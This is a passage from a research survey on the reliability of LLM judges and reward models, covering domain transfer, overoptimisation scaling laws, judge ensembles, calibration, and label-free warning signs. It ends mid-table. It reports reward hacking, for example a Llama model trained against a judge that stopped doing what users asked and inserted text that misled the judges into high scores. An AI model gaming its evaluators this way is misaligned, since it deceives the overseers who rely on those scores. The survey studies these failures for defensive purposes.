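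According to Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the hardest part of the benchmark. Each task took more than 40 hours to prepare. A developer can reuse a task's grading criteria for any number of solutions to that task, but not for other tasks.

### Code judges that assess several qualities

It is easier to get maintainers' judgement from the history of existing projects. When a programmer tries to improve a file and the project keeps the change, the new version is presumably better than the old one. Paul and colleagues used such changes, along with programming-contest solutions and code with bugs added on purpose, to build more than 350,000 preference pairs. Language models sorted the project changes by purpose, such as fixing a bug or making the code easier to read. The pairs cover five qualities of code and eight programming languages.

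The researchers trained reward models on these pairs and usually stated in the prompt which quality to judge. They then tested these models and 45 existing judges on about 8,900 other pairs. The existing judges were reasonably good at judging correctness but much worse at judging other qualities. A 70-billion-parameter reward model from Nvidia scored 88.8% on correctness and 61.3% on speed. Most existing judges also did worse on changes from real projects than on the contest problems that code benchmarks often use.

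To see whether a judge of one quality can assess another, Paul and colleagues trained versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on one quality at a time:

| Training pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 62.3% | 75.6% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 67.7% |
| Security only | 78.7% | 60.1% | 73.1% | 58.8% | 87.3% |
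| All five qualities | 91.8% | 83.7% | 92.0% | 86.1% | 93.3% |

The judge trained only on correctness gets nearly four in ten readability pairs wrong, although every pair is ordinary code in a familiar language. A developer who tested it only on correctness would not notice, because there it almost matches the judge trained on all five qualities. That full judge scored 15 points higher on readability than a judge trained on readability alone. Learning to judge one quality may help with judging the others, but the full judge also had far more training data.

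### Unfamiliar languages and codebases

Code was also a subject on which the methods found by Anthropic's automated researchers carried over poorly. Most pairs in existing tests of code judges are in Python, so they can't show how a judge does in other languages. Paul and colleagues measured this by training judges on 50,000 pairs from different sets of languages:

| Training pairs | Python | JavaScript | Java | C | C# | Go |
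|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python only | 86.0% | 83.4% | 73.5% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 72.6% |
| Java only | 81.4% | 82.1% | 87.9% | 80.3% | 78.5% | 75.4% |
| All eight languages | 85.2% | 83.6% | 87.1% | 84.6% | 82.9% | 88.0% |

The Python judge did almost as well on JavaScript as the judge trained on all eight languages, but it was 12 to 15 points worse on C, C# and Go. The pattern roughly follows when each language checks data types. Python and JavaScript check them while a program runs, whereas Java, C, C# and Go check them beforehand. So similarity between languages predicted transfer better than similarity between fields had for the management judges.

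The judge's preference training included none of these languages, but the underlying Qwen3 model had already been trained on large amounts of code in all of them. A newly invented language, or one used only within a single company, would be a much harder test.

The same caution applies to unfamiliar codebases. The full judges did well on test changes that came from different projects and a later period than the training changes. But the projects are public and the changes date from 2019 to 2021, so Qwen3 may have seen many of the improved files in pretraining. Each change also affects only one file, so a judge can do well on these pairs without learning whether a change fits the rest of a project.

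### A change that passes its tests

Another task in METR's 2025 study shows why fit matters. The agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text by counting the characters a reader sees. A computer may store one emoji as several units, which makes the counting harder. The agent's function passed all of the maintainers' tests, and METR considered it functionally correct.

METR did not use a model grader, but suppose one had scored the function with this rubric:

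| Criterion | Weight | Agent's version | Maintainer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the right part of the text | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Handles emoji and negative positions | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Reports an error if the input has the wrong type | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Is readable | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.77** |

The grader would prefer the agent's version because its error checks earn it the extra 0.7. Those checks are redundant in this codebase, and METR's reviewers listed them as a fault. The reviewers also found that the agent wrote its own code to count the characters, although the project already had a function for this. The change lacked adequate tests and documentation, and its formatting was wrong. METR judged that the change was not ready to merge and would take about 15 minutes to fix.

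Different signals could have caught these faults. A linter, a program that checks code against a project's style rules, finds formatting errors. A short script can check whether a change includes tests and documentation, though not whether they are any good. A judge shown only the new function would have to search the rest of the project to notice the duplicated counting code, much as Hu and colleagues' judge searches for documents.

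The redundant checks are the hardest to catch automatically. They don't change the result for any valid input, so tests of the function's normal behaviour would pass with or without them, and a general rubric rewards them. A judge could compare the function with similar ones in the project and notice that the others don't have these checks. Otherwise, someone who knows the project has to write the convention down or review the change.

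## What happens when a model is trained against an untested judge

A general rubric may reward redundant error checks that a project's maintainers would reject. A developer who only grades finished code with that rubric gets a few wrong verdicts, but a model trained on its scores learns to add such checks everywhere. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when training keeps raising a judge's score while true quality falls.

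### Why a good test score is not enough

A fixed test measures a judge's accuracy on answers collected beforehand. Training a model against the judge then changes the model's answers, making those the judge overrates more common.

Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that one answer in 100 is bad but gets a higher score than all the good ones. The judge is still right on about 98% of random pairs. A developer has a model write 100 answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that at least one of the 100 is overrated is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, so the developer usually ends up with a bad answer. If 5% of answers in an unseen domain are overrated, the judge's pairwise accuracy is still about 90%, but the developer gets a bad answer more than 99% of the time.

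*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. The model in training kept apologising because this earned high scores, and the training collapsed.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors accumulate. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the rubric criteria that the grader had newly credited. When GPT-4o-mini graded medical answers, the share of these new credits that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, although the grader had agreed with the panel on most criteria in a fixed test. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

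A judge's test accuracy is also a poor predictor of how well training will go. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce stronger language models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), judges with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good models. Results dropped significantly when the judge and the model were trained on different prompts or built on different base models. A developer who uses a judge in a domain it wasn't trained on creates the mismatch in prompts.

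### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed too many measurements to pay for human labels, so they used a large reward model instead of people as the *gold judge*, the more trusted evaluator in an experiment. The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a GPT-3 model's answers against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold judge.

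They optimised in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and the judge picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To compare the new answers with the original model's, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as rare answers become common. For best-of-n, it depends only on n:

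KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The highest-ranked answers become up to n times as likely, which accounts for ln n. The other term allows for lower-ranked answers, which gain less or become rarer. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the improvement over the original model. The coefficient α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the judge. On either curve, quality rises, peaks and falls, while the score given by the small judge keeps rising. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

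Larger judges and more labels both improved the gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods.

Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, a judge's preference for longer answers may be right for every length in its training data but wrong for answers longer than those. This is a reason to expect a larger β in an unseen domain, where even the original model's answers are unfamiliar to the judge.

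### An example of a larger penalty

Suppose that in the source domain α is 1 and β is 0.25, so the improvement is d(1 − 0.25d). It peaks at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. That corresponds to choosing the best of about 148 answers. Now suppose that a new domain doubles β to 0.5. The peak moves to d = 1, or about 6 answers, and the improvement there is half as large:

| Answers to choose from | d | Source domain | New domain |
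|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 148 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.50 |

A developer who found that 148 was the best number of answers to choose from in the source domain, and kept that number in the new one, would do no better than picking an answer at random. These coefficients are invented to illustrate the mechanism. They don't come from measurements of new domains, and a new domain could also lower α.

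Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit that depends on how far the labels cover new prompts. In their simplified model, the quality of each answer is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being a possible reply to a new prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the expected improvement cannot exceed:

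σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, so the expected number of labelled answers relevant to the new prompt is at most 2pM. With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the labels limit the improvement to 4.2σ. If p is one in a million, the limit is just under σ, and if no labelled answer is relevant, it is zero. Optimising harder raises K but cannot raise this limit.

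Real judges are less restricted because they can learn something about an answer from similar ones. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew with the number of labels much as the formula predicts. But they varied the number of labels and not p, so the effect of an unfamiliar domain remains untested.

### Similar judges, very different models

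Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied the gold-judge design to LLM judges. Their gold judge was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to give the same scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, while others, the *reasoning judges*, wrote an analysis first. Most of the reasoning judges had learned to do this by imitating the gold judge's analyses.

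Liu and colleagues then used the judges to train chat models on general requests. Nearly all these models eventually received almost the highest possible score from their own judge. The table shows how well some of the judges had agreed with the gold judge on a fixed test (100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and how the gold judge scored the models trained against them:

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold scores during training |
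|---|---|---|
| 14B, direct score | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, direct score, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no imitation | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from the agreement figures. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was among those that failed, and the two 4B judges differ by less than one point.

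The apparent successes were also failures. Liu and colleagues read roughly 100 outputs of a Llama model trained against the 4B judge that had imitated the gold judge. The outputs all used the same strategy of not doing what the user had asked and including text that misled the judge about their quality. The gold judge's instructions already included a warning about answers designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the gold judge still did not detect it.

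GPT-4.1, which compares answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard, also overrated the outputs. The Llama model, with only 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Another version, trained against a judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on difficult technical questions, almost level with OpenAI's o3. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might break down once models could manipulate a judge, and in this experiment the gold score did not decline.

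### When the second judge shares the first one's weaknesses

Developers often check a trained model with a second, stronger judge, but Liu and colleagues' results show how this can fail. Their training judge had learned its reasoning from the stronger "gold" judge, so it had probably picked up some of the same weaknesses, and outputs that exploited the training judge also fooled the gold judge. Models trained against reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge did not get high gold scores. A developer who trains a cheap judge on a strong model's verdicts, then uses that same model to check the result, faces the same risk.

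GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show whether another developer's model would have detected the deception.

The requests were ordinary, so anyone who read the outputs could see that they were useless. In a hard-to-supervise domain, a person who reads 100 outputs may miss a similar trick, and the high scores from two model judges would then seem to confirm that the outputs are good.

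### Stopping early

The simplest countermeasure is to stop training before true quality falls. *Rubric Dropout* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and tested it on a separate collection of research questions. The model's score from the gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600, while its score from the training judge kept rising.

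When the researchers left out about half of the criteria at each step, the model peaked at 69.8% and finished near 53%. This dropout reduced the decline, but stopping at the peak would have helped much more. Finding the peak required a gold judge, and a developer in an unseen domain has no evidence that any judge is reliable enough to serve as one.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs neither labels nor another judge. At intervals, the model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how much less probable the model makes the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel gave its highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't help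 in deciding when to stop.

However, the panel graded with the same rubric, so the signal can only show when a model has stopped improving on the criteria. It can't show that the criteria omit something important, as these rubrics probably did.

### Limiting drift

Instead of stopping training early, a developer can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this worked like early stopping. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14B judge, and none prevented overoptimisation.

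A penalty can be applied without labels from the new domain, but choosing its strength requires them. In the invented example, the best distance in the new domain was half that in the source domain, which no one could have discovered from the judge's scores alone. A KL limit found for best-of-n sampling doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the original model for the same improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that weaker optimisation does not make an unreliable judge reliable.

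The same survey describes a method that discourages outputs unlike those in the judge's training data. The method needs no new labels and keeps the model's outputs in the range where the judge is most reliable. In a domain missing from that data, though, it could discourage nearly every useful answer.

### Conservative scores from several judges

An answer that one judge overrates may get a normal score from others. A developer can therefore average several judges' scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when the judges disagree. These methods require no new labels, but they only help against errors that the judges don't share.

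Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of this many independent judges:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Four judges with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, independent ones. In one test with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5. They also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them. If every judge adds the same bonus for a confident tone, the scores look exactly as they would if confident answers were better. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though disagreement can still be a useful warning.

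Conservative scoring, which uses the lowest of several judges' scores, brought only small gains in one comparison. A very weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. At least one answer was correct for about 37% of the problems. Selecting answers by the best single judge's scores gave a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems. Using the average of all five scores raised this to 10.0%, and using the lowest of the five raised it to 10.8%, a difference of one problem.

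Training against several judges gives similar results. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. The reduction was greater when the members had been pretrained separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four models from different families. Accuracy on school mathematics rose at first, then fell while the average score kept rising. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), adding more judges with a shared bias only brings the result closer to that bias. In an unseen domain, judges that learned from similar data are likely to lack the same knowledge.

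### Refreshing the judge with new labels

A developer can also pause training, have people label the model's latest answers, retrain the judge on them and continue. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, their formula becomes:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Refreshing the judge over k rounds adds βd ln k to the final quality. Two rounds add 0.69βd, and each further doubling adds the same amount, so four add 1.39βd. The estimate assumes that α and β are the same in every round and that the distances add up, which the researchers did not test. The benefit grows with β, which may be large in an unseen domain.

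Some methods update the judge without new labels. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes one that reweights existing comparisons to match the model's current answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes giving the judge information from the model's internal states as they change. Either method may help a judge keep up with a changing model, but neither adds human judgement about the new domain. Reweighting also needs some old comparisons that resemble the new answers.

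New labels do add that judgement, but they take expert time. Gao and colleagues' reward models were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Collecting 2,000 comparisons would take about 2,000 hours per round at the pace of Baig and colleagues' experts. Current judges start from much more capable models and may need far fewer. A developer can also focus the experts' time on the answers that the judge scores highest, since further training will make those more common.

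## Warning signs of failure that need no labels

Before paying experts for new labels, a developer can run a judge on unlabelled outputs from the new domain and look for warning signs. The judge's confidence scores may be low, or its verdicts may be inconsistent with each other or with those of other judges. The outputs may differ from the judge's training data, or its internal activity may resemble its activity during earlier mistakes. These signs are cheap to measure, but a judge can be badly wrong without showing any of them.

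### Confidence and calibration

An LLM judge can state its confidence as a number, or a developer can ask it the same question ten times and count how often it gives its most common verdict. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. To measure it, researchers group verdicts by confidence and average the gaps:

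expected calibration error = Σ (group's share of verdicts) × |group's accuracy − group's average confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 70% are right, and 40 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.14. In an unseen domain, the developer can see the judge's confidence without labels but can't calculate this error, because that requires knowing how many of the verdicts are right.

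LLM judges tend to be overconfident. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues tried to correct this with probes that estimate from a judge's internal activity whether its verdict is right (*Calibrating LLM Judges*, 2025). They trained the probes on one collection of labelled pairs and tested them on two others, JudgeBench and RewardBench. For all six judges in the main comparison, the probes were better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence on JudgeBench but worse on RewardBench. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, using the probe instead of stated confidence lowered the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.077 on JudgeBench but raised it from 0.045 to 0.067 on RewardBench.

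RewardBench is easier, so high confidence happens to be justified there. A judge that always reports 95% confidence is well calibrated on tasks where it is right 95% of the time and badly calibrated on tasks where it is right 60% of the time, even though its confidence scores are the same on both.

### Moving a confidence correction to a new domain

A developer with labels from the source domain can correct the judge's confidence there and hope the correction also works elsewhere. *Temperature scaling* raises the odds to a fixed power. If the power is one half, a confidence of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 81% (about 4.4 to 1). *Platt scaling* also multiplies the odds by a constant, which can move all the scores up or down.

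Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, audited 1,176 such transfers, using 13 judges and eight domains, including school mathematics, summaries and code. The judges estimated the probability that a given answer was correct. The table covers the 448 transfers in the main experiment, which used eight small judges. A correction counts as harmful if it increased the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

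| Correction | Labels used | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the source | 34% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new domain | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the source | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the new domain made a large difference to Platt scaling and a small, uncertain one to temperature scaling. Platt scaling probably transfers badly because its constant reflects how often answers were right in the source domain. With four newer judges, whose confidence scores were better to begin with, Platt scaling fitted on the source domain did harm in 55% of transfers.

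A large difference from the source in how often answers are right was a weak warning sign that corrections would fail. The size of the difference had a correlation of only 0.25 with the harm, which could be due to chance, and 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. Measuring the difference also requires labels.

Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled data cannot guarantee calibration. Two domains can have identical inputs and confidence scores even though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the inputs and scores must report the same confidence in both, so it is off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

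### Trusting only the most confident verdicts

Sometimes a developer only needs to know which verdicts are the most reliable. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. In the audit, the uncorrected scores ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 61% of the time. This share is the *AUROC*, written as 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

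Sorting by confidence worked much better for the judges that Gong and colleagues trained on journal tiers. Across the eight fields, the most confident tenth of verdicts had an average accuracy of 94.6%, with a range from 81.7% in political science to 100% in psychology. A tenth is only 20 pitches per judge in most fields, but the pattern held for three different judges.

All these judges had learned from thousands of labelled pitches in the same field where Gong and colleagues tested them. The labels taught the judges the field's standards and how to recognize pitches that resemble examples from training. In a new field, a pitch can resemble one of those examples but belong in a different tier. The judges trained on management lost most of their advantage over guessing in the other seven fields, and Gong and colleagues do not report how accurate the judges' most confident verdicts were there.

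GPT-5.5 had no training on journal tiers, so it is a better guide to what may happen in a field the model wasn't trained on. It was right 32.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and its calibration error of 0.626 implies an average confidence of about 95%. Sorting its verdicts by confidence did not produce a reliable subset, so a developer who accepted every verdict above 90% confidence in such a field might accept mostly wrong ones.

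### Reordering and rewording

Swapping two answers should not change which one is better. If a judge picks a different answer after the swap, one of its two verdicts must be wrong, unless the answers are equally good. This gives a minimum error rate without any labels:

error rate over both orders ≥ share of pairs that flip / 2

*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Between 31.5% and 50.4% of the verdicts flipped when the order of the answers was swapped. Qwen3-8B flipped on 37.3% of the pairs, and at least one of the two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, so at least 18.6% of its verdicts were wrong. Repeating a comparison in the same order is no substitute for swapping. Repeating 100 comparisons changed no verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47 of them.

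Passing the test is only weak evidence that a verdict is right. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were correct 60 to 69% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Other checks detect sets of verdicts that cannot all be true. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, at least one preference is wrong. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts such violations within sets of four or five answers and reports a method that lowers their rate by 11 to 37 percentage points in sets of five, without retraining the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses consistency checks to rate judges without human labels. Human annotators did poorly on the same checks, especially on harder questions, so some inconsistency is normal even for qualified people.

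A developer can also reword the request without changing its meaning. In the RMGAP tests, this often changed a judge's ranking of the answers.

A judge that always prefers the longer answer passes all these tests. Neither swapping nor rewording changes which answer is longer, and if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. Consistency checks reveal unstable verdicts, but they can miss shortcuts learned in the source domain because a judge can apply those consistently.

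### What disagreement between judges reveals

If two judges pick different answers, one of them is wrong. Let p₁ and p₂ be their error rates and b the share of pairs on which both are wrong. Then:

disagreement = p₁ + p₂ − 2b

Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1%, and they disagree on 18% (10 + 10 − 2). If both are wrong on 8%, they disagree on only 4%. The judges are equally accurate in both cases, but a developer who looked only at disagreement would probably trust them more in the second case.

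Without labels, the developer can conclude only that the judges' average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree. That means at least 9% for the first pair and at least 2% for the second, although the true rate is 10% for both.

The overlap also determines how useful a second judge is for catching mistakes. With independent errors, disagreement exposes nine out of ten of a judge's errors. With an 8% overlap, it exposes two out of ten. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this share with pairs of probes, each reading the internal activity of a different model to decide whether claims were true. Disagreement exposed only 39 to 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. Their formula relates the overlap to the correlation ρ between the errors:

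b = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In the example with an 8% overlap, ρ is 0.07 / 0.09, or 0.78.

### Judges from different companies

Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors, but so do more accurate models. In the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. The share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe that share did not fall.

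*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three judges were 91 to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for the effective number of judges, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of ten judges built on small open models had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

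The leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the small models' errors. Combining the two groups therefore gave more independent evidence, though not always better verdicts. On RewardBench, a majority vote was right 93.3% of the time with the three leading judges and 91.5% with a mixed group of 11 judges. On a safety dataset where the leading judges were much less accurate, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

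Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three model judges with three human annotators on analyses of human rights cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about how comprehensive the analyses were was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the humans. Each model's ratings correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the human consensus. That consensus is unreliable when the annotators agree so little, so the models may be better judges than these correlations suggest. Their agreement is still little evidence that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges agreed more with one another than with the labels, even when the judges were of different kinds and came from different companies.

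Shared training data has a similar effect. Gong and colleagues' four management judges all chose the same tier for 51 of 120 pitches and were right on 36 of those 51 (71%).

The correlation between judges can be misleading too. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs where a group of order-sensitive judges already favoured the rejected answer. As they increased the share of reversed labels to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. This would normally mean the judges had become more independent, but the accuracy of the verdicts with the strongest majorities also fell, to 79%. The experiment was artificial, but such groups also exist in unaltered data. Removing one cluster of similar judges corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majority verdicts on RewardBench.

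### Shared contradictions

Gorbett and colleagues combine disagreement with consistency checks to find some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two judges each accept both claims, they share an error.

Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim. A developer can count those six without knowing any arithmetic, because both judges have contradicted themselves. In the other four, at least one judge rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself.

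The most troublesome case is a pair on which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts look the same as if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no label-free method can guarantee a higher minimum number of shared errors than this count of shared contradictions. After they corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", the count captured 30 to 78% of the shared errors in the models' stated verdicts, depending on the dataset. With probes trained to give opposite answers to opposite claims, it captured as little as 5%.

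### Finding the pairs that judges dispute most

Disagreement is more useful for deciding which pairs to label. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026), Luo, Cao and colleagues rescaled the scores of ten reward models to run from 0 to 1. For every two models, A and B, they then looked for the pairs of answers with the largest discrepancy:

discrepancy = |(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|

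If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.3, and reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.8, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.4)|, or 1.0. The researchers generated five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and kept the ten pairs of answers with the largest discrepancies for each of the 45 combinations of reward models. That left 450 comparisons to label instead of 10,000. Rankings of the reward models based on these pairs were stable across five runs, while rankings based on randomly chosen pairs varied much more.

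The reward models agreed with the final labels on 24.9 to 91.6% of their disputed pairs. These figures show which judge to trust when two conflict, but they don't estimate accuracy in general. When two judges pick opposite answers, one is right and the other wrong, so the average has to be close to 50%, and it was 49.9%. The ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench 2, and one Skywork model that had done well there came last.

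The method needs labels only to settle the disputes, not to select the pairs. Luo and colleagues got these labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which matched the majority vote of three researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs. The prompts came from familiar benchmarks in subjects such as school mathematics and general knowledge, so this agreement doesn't show that a model could settle disputes in a field where experts struggle. The method also never selects a pair on which all ten reward models make the same mistake with similar scores.

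### Distance from the training data

A developer can train a simple classifier to distinguish source-domain inputs from new-domain inputs. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means it always can.

In the audit by Afrin and Shihab, a classifier that used only the words in the questions identified nearly every domain as new (median AUROC 1.0), but it could not predict which corrections would fail there. The size of the shift in the judge's confidence scores between domains did not predict the error either. Only the judge's error on 16 labelled examples from the new domain predicted it reliably.

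Another method gives more weight to source examples that resemble the new domain. Its *effective sample size* is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each example, and it normally falls when only a few source examples are relevant. In the audit, the domains had almost no wording in common, so the method gave all the examples nearly the same weight. This produced a misleadingly reassuring median effective sample size of 23.9 out of a possible 24. The method worked in an artificial test with overlapping domains but made no difference on the real ones.

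These results concern only the wording of questions. Distances between a judge's internal states might be more informative, but distance can raise false alarms in any representation. For example, a classifier could easily tell Python from JavaScript, yet the code judge trained only on Python worked almost as well on JavaScript.

Measuring distance from the judge's training data also doesn't detect changes in what counts as good work. A new project's code may look just like the code in that data, even though its maintainers reject error checks that other projects welcome.

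### Signals in the judge's activations

A judge's internal activity can contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. Shaik and colleagues trained a probe to read a judge's activity just before its first verdict and predict whether swapping the answers would change that verdict. Training the probe requires no quality labels, because swapping the answers shows whether the verdict changes.

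On JudgeBench, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85 for the four judges. They did better than a predictor that combined the judge's choice, its stated confidence, the probabilities of its two possible verdicts and the lengths of the answers. The probes also worked without adjustment on a second benchmark, reaching AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

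A probe like this could let a developer skip many of the second comparisons. But it only predicts whether a verdict depends on the order, and many verdicts that don't are still wrong. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outside developers don't have for closed models.

Predicting errors directly seems to transfer less well. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two probes had both accepted. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on new claims from the same dataset, but fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on datasets it had not seen, roughly halving its advantage over guessing. Training the detector also required labels showing which claims were false.

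### Predicting failures on a new kind of agent task

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Formalism Trap*, tried to predict when an agent's reasoning would fool a judge. They generated 22,500 trajectories on general research questions, programming tasks and long conversations. The prompts contained misleading information and a claim that other models had reached a consensus. They counted a failure when the judge scored the agent's use of evidence above 3 out of 5 but the record marked its final answer as wrong.

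Another language model described each trajectory with labels such as "social conformity" or "procedural obfuscation", and the researchers grouped these labels into 531 categories. A statistical model then learned which categories were associated with failures on two kinds of task, and predicted failures on the third. Its AUROC averaged 0.75 and was similar for all three kinds of task.

An AUROC of 0.75 can still mean many missed failures or false alarms. Shehata and Li give these figures only for an ordinary split, in which the training and test trajectories covered the same kinds of task. *Recall* is the share of failures that the predictor flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged trajectories that are failures:

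| Setting | Recall | Precision |
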